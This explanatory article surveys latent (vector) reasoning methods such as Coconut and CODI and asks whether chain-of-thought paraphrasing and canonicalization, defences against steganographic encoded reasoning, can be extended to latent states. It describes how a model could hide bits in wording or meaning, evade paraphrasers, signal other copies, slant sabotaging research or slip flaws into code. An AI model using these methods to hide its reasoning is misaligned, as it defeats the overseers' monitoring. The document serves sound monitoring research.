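# Paraphrasing and Canonicalizing Latent Reasoning Vectors

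## How models reason in text and in vectors

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Such models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and automated monitors can read the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. They can also reword it before the model continues, which preserves the meaning but removes much of what the choice of words could hide. Some experimental models instead carry their intermediate reasoning from one step to the next as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and produce words only for the answer. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and the vector a latent state. They do not yet know whether a latent state can be rewritten in a similar way, to remove content that an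 observer cannot see while keeping what the model needs, or how much accuracy this would lose and how much compute it would use.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a useful example because much of the published work on latent reasoning retrains it. Its small version has 12 layers and a width of 768, meaning that each vector passed between layers contains 768 numbers.

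The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 50,000 in GPT-2. For each input token $x$, the model looks up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. This row is the token's embedding, $e(x)$. The first layer takes the embedding, mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and outputs a new vector of the same length. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. These output vectors are called hidden states. The most important one here is the last hidden state, $h_t$, which the top layer produces at the newest position $t$.

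To turn $h_t$ back into a word, the model multiplies it by a second matrix, $W$, which has one row per token. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling procedure either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or picks the most likely one. That token's embedding becomes the input at position $t+1$, and the process repeats.

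Much of the case for reading the chain of thought rests on a limit in how transformers pass information from one position to the next. Inside a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones. Later positions can consult the stored vectors of earlier positions (the key-value cache), but this never carries information back to a lower layer. Only the sampled token re-enters at the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of successive steps therefore has to pass through written tokens somewhere. For hard enough tasks, the model needs the chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default read it because models pick up human habits of language in training. Proponents of this argument concede that even when some reasoning appears in the text, other relevant reasoning may stay inside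 the layers, and the written part could look harmless.

### Feeding the vector back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, changed one link in this cycle. Their method, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), drops the sampling while the model reasons and hands $h_t$ itself to the bottom layer as the next input. Write $F$ for the stack of layers and $e_t$ for the vector that enters at position $t$, so that $h_t = F(e_1, \dots, e_t)$. The two update rules are then

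$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Text:} \quad & x_{t+1} \sim \operatorname{softmax}(W h_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1}) \\
\text{Coconut:} \quad & e_{t+1} = h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The hidden state $h_t$ can replace a token embedding as the model's input because the two vectors have the same number of dimensions and a normalization step after the last layer keeps $h_t$ from growing too large. In text reasoning, as Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) describe it in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, each input must be a token embedding. For GPT-2, that means one of about 50,000 isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, whereas a latent state can be any point in that space. Latent reasoning also involves no sampling, so the same question produces the same latent states every time.

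In a Coconut run, the model takes in the question and then a marker that opens latent mode. It produces a preset number of latent states, each of which requires one pass through the layers. A second marker closes latent mode, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose the stopping point. It worked about as well as a preset number, so they kept the preset number because it was simpler.

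### Training away the written steps

An off-the-shelf GPT-2 has never received its own last hidden state as an input and has not learned to do anything useful with it. Hao and colleagues therefore start from written reasoning and remove it in stages. One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. John cuts the grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, John cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches, and each cut costs $100; how much does John pay in a year? The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3, and 100 × 3 = 300. For these problems the team replaces each written step with two latent states, which gives this schedule:

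| Stage | Latent states | Written steps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | all four |
| 1 | 2 | steps 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 4 | steps 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 6 | step 4 |
| Final | 6 | none, only the answer |

Stage $k$ replaces the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent states, where the designer chooses $c$. At every stage, training grades the model only on the text after the latent states, so the latent states have no target of their own. They improve because the whole chain is differentiable. With no sampling step between them, training can trace an error in the answer back through each latent state and adjust the weights that produced it. This is slow because $n$ latent states need $n+1$ passes, run one after another.

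Coconut's accuracy depends heavily on the schedule. It reaches 34.1% on GSM8K with the schedule, but when Hao and colleagues trained a model on the final stage from the start, accuracy fell to 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model that answers with no intermediate reasoning. So the method relies on written reasoning to guide training. Yet the objective doesn't require a latent state to encode the step it replaced, only to help predict what comes next. We therefore can't assume that the "meaning" to preserve when changing a latent state's form is the deleted sentence.

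*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stages with a teacher. A single network learns to solve each problem both with written steps and with six latent states, and a penalty pulls its hidden states in the latent version toward those in the written version at the token just before the answer. CODI also passes each latent state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back. The two methods have become standard test subjects. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for instance, studies both on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

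### What developers gain and overseers lose

The most obvious advantage of reasoning in vectors is speed. On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues count an average of 25 generated tokens for written reasoning and about 8 for Coconut, including latent states. The time per problem falls from 0.26 to 0.09 seconds, but accuracy also falls. On ProntoQA, a set of synthetic logic puzzles, the count drops from 92.5 to 9. Coconut's accuracy gains over answering directly are smaller in bigger models. With Llama 3-8B, it scores 43.6% on GSM8K, compared with 42.2% without reasoning. Hao and colleagues tentatively attribute the small gain to the larger model's heavier training on language.

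The other attraction is that a vector might represent several options at once, whereas a written token commits to one. Hao and colleagues looked for this in ProsQA, a set of puzzles in which the model must find a path through a web of invented categories. They interrupted the latent reasoning and measured how likely the model was to name each category next. In one puzzle, the most likely category after the first step was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After the second step it was "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. They interpret this as breadth-first search, in which the model explores all branches one level at a time. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a theory of how training could produce such a state. It shows that, under mild conditions, a quantity measuring the strength of the model's local search stays bounded, which leads the model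 to give comparable weight to several plausible paths.

The speed gain is real, but later experiments cast doubt on the parallel search, at least in models that start from ordinary pretraining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of parallel options only in small models trained from scratch. In a pretrained GPT-2 that they fine-tuned with Coconut, the final answer dominated from the first latent state onward. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found that a latent state can hold several candidates, but that the model drops some of them before exploring them properly. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, saw the same search-like pattern in a control model that feeds no vector back and has fixed, learned tokens in the latent positions instead.

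Aswal and colleagues also ran a simpler test, deleting the latent states. Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA, because the model had learned to solve those puzzles directly from the question. Showing that altered latent states cause no loss on ProsQA therefore reveals very little, and arithmetic problems like those in GSM8K are a more informative test.

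When a model reasons in vectors, overseers have no text to read or reword. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. The institute's testing suggests that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. Commercial products have raised a milder form of this concern. Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) recounts a press report that OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several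 times before it produces a token. Hashim also recounts the reply from OpenAI's chief scientist that Astra's depth of computation stays within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

A vector's storage capacity adds to the worry. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares a token of about 15 bits with a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers, which takes up 40,960 bits, or roughly 2,700 times as much. These are storage sizes, and a model may be able to reliably write and recover only a small part of those bits, so the ratio is only an upper limit on the problem.

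### Filters and readouts

An overseer can either read out a latent state or filter it. A readout translates a copy of the state for someone to inspect, and the model continues with the original. A filter changes the vector that the model takes in, so all later reasoning depends on the changed version.

In one problem that Shen and colleagues work through, they multiply the second of CODI's six latent states by the vocabulary's embeddings, the same kind of scoring that normally produces a word. The best match is "7", an intermediate result in the calculation. This is a readout, because the observer sees "7" while the model continues with the full vector. A filter would instead discard the vector and feed the model the embedding of "7". Anything else the vector held would then no longer reach the next step by that route, and if the model needed some of it for the arithmetic, it would be more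 likely to get the answer wrong.

In symbols, Aswal and colleagues write the general latent update as $e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$, where $g$ does nothing in Coconut and is the small extra network in CODI. A filter $f$ goes between that output and the next input:

$$
e_{t+1} = f\big(g(h_t)\big)
$$

A readout computes an extra quantity without changing the update rule. For example, Hao and colleagues calculate $\operatorname{softmax}(W h_t)$ in latent mode only to inspect it.

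Readouts take little compute and cannot harm accuracy, but a legible readout doesn't prove that the model relies on what it shows. When Aswal and colleagues decoded the latent positions of several models on arithmetic, the control model with no feedback produced correct intermediate results more often than CODI did. Decoding can also miss information that the model does rely on. A filter gives a firmer guarantee because the next step receives only what the filter lets through, although information can still bypass it through the key-value cache.

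Text reasoning already contains a severe filter of this kind, because sampling reduces $h_t$ to one token from the vocabulary. A paraphraser then rewords the sampled text. Coconut removes the sampling, so a filter for latent states has to do the work of both the sampling and the paraphraser.

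## What paraphrasing and canonicalization do to written reasoning

Written reasoning can carry more than it states, because there is nearly always more than one way to say the same thing. One step in the lawn-mowing problem establishes that John cuts the grass three times a year. If a model has eight equally natural ways to write this, its choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The model can recover those bits later if it has learned what each choice stands for, but a person reading the sentence learns only how often John cuts the grass. Ten such steps could carry 30 bits. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography, and when a model hides steps of its own reasoning this way, researchers call it encoded reasoning.

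In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) estimated how much choice a model has in writing an answer by adding up the uncertainty in a small Llama model's next-token predictions over the whole answer. The average was 783 bits for general instructions and 521 bits for math questions. These totals include choices about what to say as well as how to say it, so the amount from wording alone is smaller.

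Roger and Greenblatt also built a case in which hidden content helps a model. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to answer political questions in line with the user's views, which required a small calculation to identify the presidential election mentioned in the user's biography. After training to answer directly, the model matched the user's views 54% of the time. When it was trained to begin with one of 18 bland opening sentences, each standing for one election year, it matched them 80% of the time. Openings chosen at random brought no gain. However, people designed the code, and the model failed to learn it in two of six training runs. Roger and Greenblatt also cite earlier evidence that models of the time did not depend on exact phrasing in math and logic problems, so it is unlikely that those models were already encoding reasoning in their phrasing.

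Such a code is a concern because it could let a model do extensive reasoning that a reader can't follow. Long reasoning has to pass through written tokens, but the model could hide intermediate results in its wording.

### A random wording or a fixed one

Paraphrasing and canonicalization both take the choice of wording away from the model. Treat a text as a meaning $m$ together with a wording $w$. Its information content, or entropy $H$, then splits into two parts:

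$$
H(m, w) = H(m) + H(w \mid m)
$$

The second term is the free choice, the uncertainty about the wording that remains once the meaning is known. An ideal paraphraser ignores $w$ and draws a new wording $w'$ at random from all those that express $m$. An ideal canonicalizer always outputs the same wording for $m$. In both cases the new wording depends on the old text only through its meaning, so

$$
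I(w; w' \mid m) = 0
$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The paraphraser replaces the model's choice with noise, and the canonicalizer leaves no choice at all.

Real rewriters fall short of these ideals in different ways. A paraphraser may keep some of the original phrases, or replace one form with another so consistently that the new form reveals the old one. If even a faint trace of the original wording survives, a sender can repeat the message until the noise averages out. A canonicalizer is predictable, and applying it a second time changes nothing, but any variation its rules don't cover passes through unchanged every time.

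Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested canonicalization with a system that rewrites outgoing messages by fixed rules, mapping each group of equivalent wordings to one form. Metere hid random bits in four kinds of wording choice and gave the receiver full knowledge of the scheme. Without the rewriter, the receiver recovered the bits almost perfectly. With it, accuracy fell to 51.6%, about chance, and the measured information fell to zero. The rules cover the same kinds of choice that the test used, so the result shows that they work as designed, but not that they would remove other kinds of code. Metere argues that a second rewriter, which uses a language model, would also remove quirks of phrasing that no list of rules could anticipate, but left it out of the benchmark because its output varies from run to run.

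### How Roger and Greenblatt measured the loss

Roger and Greenblatt test paraphrasing with a sender and a rewriter. The sender, usually GPT-4, receives a question and a random string of bits, and must write a good answer that also encodes the string. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model that the defender trusts, rewords the answer. A decoder given the sender's scheme then tries to recover the string from the reworded answer. GPT-4 also judges the answers, before and after rewording, against a reference answer. An answer's quality score is the share of comparisons it wins.

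Roger and Greenblatt wrote the hiding schemes themselves instead of waiting for a model to invent one, and they let the schemes call language models freely. If these schemes are at least as good as anything a model would learn, the number of bits that survive rewording is an upper limit on how much the model could hide. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that models trained for a long time by trial and error might still find tricks that people would not think of.

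They used 256 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of varied and often open-ended instructions, and 254 from AQUA-RAT, a set of math problems. On the math problems, they judged only how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was correct. They also tried two instructions for the rewriter. In the first, they asked it to change the phrasing and format while keeping all the information. In the second, they also gave it the question and told it to keep only what was relevant to answering.

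### From recovered messages to bits

The experiment yields a frequency $f$, the share of answers from which the decoder recovers the whole $n$-bit string without error. Roger and Greenblatt convert this into a capacity by assuming that the string either arrives perfectly or turns into any of the $2^n - 1$ wrong strings with equal probability. Capacity is then the $n$ bits sent minus the uncertainty that remains after decoding:

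$$
C = n - h(f) - (1-f) \log_2 (2^n - 1)
$$

Here $h(f) = -f \log_2 f - (1-f) \log_2 (1-f)$ is the uncertainty about whether the string arrived intact. The last term is the uncertainty about which wrong string replaced it, if one did.

Suppose the decoder recovers a 30-bit string 10% of the time. Then $h(0.1)$ is 0.47 bits and the last term is 0.9 × 30 = 27 bits, so the capacity is 30 − 0.47 − 27, or about 2.5 bits per answer. This is slightly less than the simpler estimate of 10% of 30, or 3 bits, because the decoder's output doesn't indicate which strings are correct.

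The formula also gives sensible values at the extremes, with $C = n$ for perfect recovery and $C = 0$ for blind guessing, where $f = 1/2^n$. A long message that is rarely recovered can carry more information than a short one that often is. A 4-bit string recovered half the time carries only about 1 bit, less than half as much as the 30-bit string in the example.

The all-or-nothing assumption makes the estimate too low, since a string with 29 of 30 bits correct counts as a complete failure. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other ways of estimating capacity and reached the same conclusions.

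### At most about 3 bits per kilobyte

Before rewording, some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Rewording almost always cut this to below 2 bits, and only the schemes that damaged the answers most still carried more than 1 bit. Average answer length ranged from about 750 to 1,300 characters, and Roger and Greenblatt summarize the result as at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

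The effect on quality depended on the task. On AlpacaEval, rewording lowered the scores of answers with nothing hidden in them by 8%. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. To check whether GPT-3.5, which did the rewording, was solving the math problems again by itself, Roger and Greenblatt had it write fresh reasoning with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The results were worse than when it reworded GPT-4's reasoning, so the reworded text kept most of what GPT-4 had contributed. At October 2023 prices, rewording added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4. It also made the user wait about 50% longer, because the rewriter was only about twice as fast as GPT-4.

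Some bits get through because the rewriter can mistake a hidden message for ordinary content and copy it. Suppose the rewriter and the decoder each detect an $n$-bit message with probability $q$, independently. The message arrives when the decoder detects it and the rewriter does not, so the capacity is roughly $nq(1-q)$, or 7.5 bits for $n = 30$ and $q = 0.5$. Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a judge that penalizes answers containing suspicious strings. One scheme that checked its own answers with such a judge before sending them still got an average of 2 bits past the rewriter, with only a small loss of quality.

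Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is low enough depends on what the model uses the bits for. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this rate makes encoded reasoning mostly useless, which is plausible for a model that needs to store many intermediate results. But a 100-kilobyte chain of thought could still carry up to 300 bits, and a model needs only one bit to signal to another copy of itself that it is time to act.

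### Content that belongs to the meaning

A rewriter that preserves a text's meaning also preserves any information encoded in that meaning. Roger and Greenblatt noted that when a model illustrates an abstract idea, its choice of example may carry information, and a weaker rewriter may be unable to find another example that works as well. In an extreme case, the text contains a large prime number for use in cryptography, and the rewriter may be unable to produce another even if it flags the prime as possibly chosen to carry information.

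Three papers from 2026 show that the problem is general. *Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues) shows that paraphrasing does not remove content carried by what a model chooses to do rather than how it describes it. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May) finds that messages carried by habits of reasoning survive rewording better than messages carried by particular words, in all four models tested. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues) reports that, after rewording, a trained decoder still read content carried by meaning correctly at least 95% of the time.

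More aggressive rewording did not solve the problem. Anwar and colleagues compared a mild rewriter with one instructed to disrupt every possible hiding place while keeping the meaning. The aggressive rewriter removed much more of what was hidden in wording and format, but almost nothing of what was hidden in the meaning. It also damaged the legitimate content of 16% of the texts, compared with about 3% for the mild one. In one case it changed a person's annual expenses to monthly expenses of the same amount, overstating them twelvefold.

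Developers also cannot simply do without the chain of thought. When Zhou and May told models to give only a final answer, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 28 to 43 points on a set of math problems.

A more promising reply is to tell the rewriter what to look for. Zhou and May gave it a description of the reasoning habit that carried the message, with instructions to flatten that habit and leave the rest of the meaning alone. The messages were four or five bits long on average. On GPQA, the share of messages that the receiver recovered in full fell by 58 to 72 percentage points:

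| Model | Recovered after standard rewording | Recovered after targeted rewording | Wrong bits, standard | Wrong bits, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.0% | 40.9% | 0.2% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 91.9% | 20.2% | 1.9% | 35.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89.4% | 19.7% | 2.4% | 37.4% |

Random guessing would get about half the bits wrong, so some of the message still gets through. The test covers only one habit and one set of questions, and the defender knew which habit to look for, whereas a real overseer might have to guess. Some reasoning habits also help a model reach the right answer, so standardizing them could reduce accuracy.

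Krzyzanowski and colleagues go further and take the choice away from the model. At each decision point, a small trusted model that has not seen the hidden message writes the first few tokens of the next segment, and the stronger model has to continue from there. In a synthetic math setting with a known code, this cut capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision point while task accuracy stayed at 96%. The method does not guarantee that meaning is preserved, since the trusted model's tokens may change the course of the reasoning.

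### Slanted reasoning in plain words

Another objection to paraphrasing is that it doesn't help when the reasoning hides nothing in its wording. Suppose a developer asks a model to research ways of controlling AI systems, and the model would prefer the research to fail. It could follow one sensible but fruitless idea after another and report that it was making little progress. Each sentence would mean what it appeared to mean, so a paraphrase would keep the same fruitless ideas.

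Anwar and colleagues offer a measure that separates this case from steganography. They compare the model under suspicion with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any private code. Each model attempts a task with and without the reasoning text, and its improvement, for instance in accuracy, is the usable information $I$ that it gets from the text. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

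$$
\Delta = I_{\text{suspect}} - I_{\text{trusted}}
$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by $I_{\text{suspect}}$ gives the share of the text's usefulness that the trusted model cannot use. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips in a private vocabulary. The model's reasoning text improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The share was 0.92, so a model without the vocabulary gained only about 4 points from the same text.

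Slanted reasoning does not produce such a gap. In another experiment, a model learned to summarize loan applications from biased data in which the applicant's nationality determined the outcome. Training penalized any explicit mention of nationality, so the model wrote its summaries in a positive or negative tone instead. Both the trained model and the original could then predict the loan decision from a summary with 88% accuracy. The bias affected the decision, but any capable reader could pick up the tone. Detecting this bias calls for a monitor that judges the reasoning, since a paraphraser that preserves the tone does not help.

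People disagree about how much paraphrasing does against a malicious model. Its defenders argue that serious sabotage takes many steps to work out. A model trying to plant a subtle flaw in a program first has to devise one, and must carry its partial results forward without a reader noticing. Paraphrasing removes the easiest way to do this, which is to hide them in the choice of words. Sceptics reply that the model could attach a second meaning to the plain content itself, so that every paraphrase of "I should write unit tests now" would carry the same hidden message. But the visible reasoning would then have to make sense at each step while also encoding whatever the hidden reasoning requires, which is hard. Zhou and May's experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because their sender had the whole message before it began to hide it, whereas a model still working out a plan doesn't yet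 have everything it will need to write down.

### Four things the defense relies on

Paraphrasing and canonicalization need four things that text supplies at least in part, and that vectors may not. One is a notion of when two messages mean the same thing. People and language models mostly agree on this for everyday sentences, but in computer code, knowing whether two commands can be swapped may take a deep understanding of the whole program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing text that is hard to reword, for example by requiring a model to use standard examples and common coding conventions. This amounts to asking the model to canonicalize its own writing. They tested only general instructions and math, and expect code and scientific papers to be harder.

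The defense also needs a trusted rewriter that can preserve the reasoning but not the hidden message. One that can read the code might carry the message over, while one that is too weak will garble the reasoning. GPT-3.5 was close enough to GPT-4 to reword its math well, but Roger and Greenblatt warn that the loss of quality may become too great if the best model developers can trust falls far behind the best model they use. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), using a paraphraser during training pushes a model to write in a form the paraphraser understands, but could also teach the model codes that survive paraphrasing. The roadmap describes an earlier experiment in which two models trained against a paraphraser still managed to communicate secretly. The roadmap suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very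 different one, in the hope that a code fitted to the first would fail against the second.

Third, the model has to be able to work from the reworded text. Its key-value cache also has to be rebuilt, or it will still hold vectors computed from the original wording. In Zhou and May's experiment, models given a complete chain of thought supplied the final answer about equally well, to within roughly 1%, whether or not the chain had been reworded. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased the reasoning of a newer Claude model. A base model trained on the paraphrases solved math problems about as well as one trained on the originals. Accuracy was slightly lower when Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased the reasoning in separate chunks.

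That result is not fully reassuring because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, equal accuracy could mean either that the original text had nothing hidden in it or that the paraphraser failed to remove what was there. The base model also had a chance to adapt to the new wording during training. A stricter test is to interrupt a model while it reasons, reword what it has just written, and let it continue. In a comment on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a reader mentions an exploratory version of this test and calls the outcome bad news.

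Finally, people have to be able to read the result. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for a small steganographic gap and penalizing it whenever the rewrite changed the first model's answer. The gap almost disappeared. The text remained as useful to the first model as before, but the trusted model could now use it too, because the rewriter had made the meaning of the private vocabulary explicit. With text, an overseer can compare the two versions to check that the rewriter kept the meaning, and can then judge that meaning, including any part that no rewording would remove.

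## What it would mean to paraphrase a vector

A reader can usually judge whether a sentence and its paraphrase mean the same thing, but nobody can do this with two lists of 768 numbers. Latent states have no inherent interpretation as text, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) notes, so the designer of a filter needs a definition of "same meaning" that works without a human reader. Given such a definition, the concepts of paraphrasing and canonicalization extend easily from wordings to latent states.

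Two latent states might count as equivalent if they lie close together, have the same effect on what the model later writes, or would lead a listener to the same beliefs.

### Closeness in space

Closeness is the easiest of these to compute. The best evidence against using it as a test of paraphrase comes from experiments that store text in vectors. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model, put one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned the vector until the model reproduced a chosen passage. They repeated this from different random starting points for each 64-token passage. Every vector they kept reproduced its passage perfectly, yet vectors for the same passage lay far apart. Hardly any pair had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and many were no more alike than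 vectors for different passages. Moving in a straight line between two working vectors introduced errors in every case they examined.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, likewise found equally good vectors almost at right angles to each other. The space has some order, though: Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, report that working vectors form connected local regions. A trained model's latent states may be better organized, because the same computation produces them all, whereas each of these vectors came from its own search.

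Two vectors can therefore do the same job without being close, and close vectors can do different jobs because a network can learn to amplify tiny differences. Closeness also doesn't sort vectors into the groups that canonicalization needs, since A may be far from C even if both are close to B. A canonicalizer has to draw borders somewhere, and two nearly identical vectors on either side of a border will get different representatives.

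One could instead compare the internal activity that two inputs produce in the model. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum post, considers matching latent states with sentences this way, but finds several problems. A latent state may stand for several words, so the two inputs may produce different numbers of internal vectors. Quite different inputs can also produce the same activity, and searching for text that produces a given activity often yields gibberish.

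### Equal effect on later outputs

A definition based on effects avoids the problem of scattered vectors. Write $p(y \mid c, h)$ for the probability that the model later writes $y$, given the context $c$ and the latent state $h$. Then $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if

$$
p(y \mid c, h) = p(y \mid c, h') \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and } c
$$

However, this definition also protects hidden content. Suppose a model is writing a program, and its latent state holds both how many times a loop should run and a bit $b$ that determines whether the model slips a flaw into the code. Two states that differ only in $b$ lead to different programs, so they aren't equivalent, and a filter that preserves every effect must keep them distinct. An observer of the output would learn as much about $b$ with the filter as without it. Such a filter can remove only content that never affects what the model writes.

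The designer therefore has to say which effects count. The usable information that Anwar and colleagues measure allows for this, because the gain need not be in accuracy. It can be in any utility function $u$ that scores a reader's response against the correct answer $y$:

$$
I_u(h) = \max_{d}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(y, d(x, h))\big] - \max_{d}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(y, d(x))\big]
$$

Here $x$ is the question, and $d$ ranges over a class of readers with limited abilities. A French message has no usable information for readers who know only English, however many bits it contains. If $u$ rewards only a correct loop count, a filter can keep $I_u$ high while scrambling the bit that controls the flaw.

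If $u$ is too narrow, the filter may destroy things the user cares about but the designer forgot to score, and if it is too broad, the hidden bit survives. Even a well-chosen $u$ preserves hidden intermediate results that help the model reach the correct answer, because they raise the score like any other useful content. Removing them would reduce accuracy, so a filter can at most push the model to carry them in a form that an observer can read.

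### Equal effect on a listener's beliefs

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed a definition for a related problem. They trained pairs of artificial agents to play cooperative games by exchanging vectors of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. They then used transcripts of people playing the same games to look for a human phrase that matched each vector.

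They define a message's meaning as the belief it gives a listener about the speaker's situation. If the speaker observes $x_a$ and the listener observes $x_b$, a message $z$ produces the belief

$$
\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)
$$

The difference in meaning between $z$ and a candidate translation $z'$ is then

$$
q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', x_b)\big) \Big]
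$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The average runs over situations in which players are likely to use the messages, and $q$ is zero when both always produce the same belief.

Andreas and colleagues considered preserving the listener's behavior instead, but rejected this because it can require a misleading translation. Suppose one language has a separate word for each of three shapes, while another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief, but only "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever.

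Preserving beliefs still partly protects behavior. If $q$ is at most $D$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rational listener who receives the translation loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward. With $D = 0.005$, the loss is at most 0.1. In practice, the translations were only modestly informative. A simulated human guessing which of two driving situations an agent's message came from was right 57% of the time with belief-matching translations and 50% of the time with random ones. Agents that shared a language were right 85% of the time.

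For latent reasoning, the speaker would be the model at one step, and the listener the model at the next. The definition is attractive because the designer can list the facts that beliefs should cover, such as the intermediate results of a calculation. But it assumes a cooperative speaker. *Reflections on Neuralese* imagines one latent state that means "I'm going to faithfully implement this code" and another that means the model will deceive the user while doing so. Both indicate the same situation, a request for secure code, so a translator that recovers only the situation would treat them as equivalent. A readout would then hide the deception, and a paraphraser would sometimes replace a deceptive state with an honest one, or the reverse. The designer could separate the two states by adding the model's intentions to the list of facts, but would then need examples in which the true intention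 is known.

None of the three definitions is adequate alone. The most practical substitute is a narrow version of equal effects, in which a paraphrase is valid if the model still answers a fixed set of questions correctly. This is easy to measure but does not show what else the filtered state carries, so it needs a separate measure of capacity.

### How much one vector can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, as many as nearly 4,000 tokens can carry.

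Storage size is only an upper limit on usable capacity. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents the results of their tools as vectors, puts the comparison in a form that allows for this. For $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ and $m$ vectors,

$$
C_{\text{text}} = n \log_2 |V|, \qquad C_{\text{latent}} = m \, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B
$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of dimensions that the model can use independently and $B$ is the number of levels it can tell apart in each. If a model could use only 100 dimensions and distinguish four levels in each, a vector would carry 200 bits, still as much as 12 tokens. Noise lowers $B$, which is the idea behind one family of filters.

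To measure how much text a vector can store, Kuratov and colleagues lengthened the passage until the model could no longer predict at least 99% of the tokens. They also calculated the information gain, which is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the passage. This excludes what the model could predict without the vector.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Storage, bits | Longest book passage, tokens | Longest random passage, tokens | Information gain on books, bits |
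|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12,288 | 80 | 65 | 396 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 |

The largest model used about 7% of the storage. The passages of random words were half as long, but random words are harder to guess, so its information gain on them was almost the same, at 4,541 bits. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and with 16 of them Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

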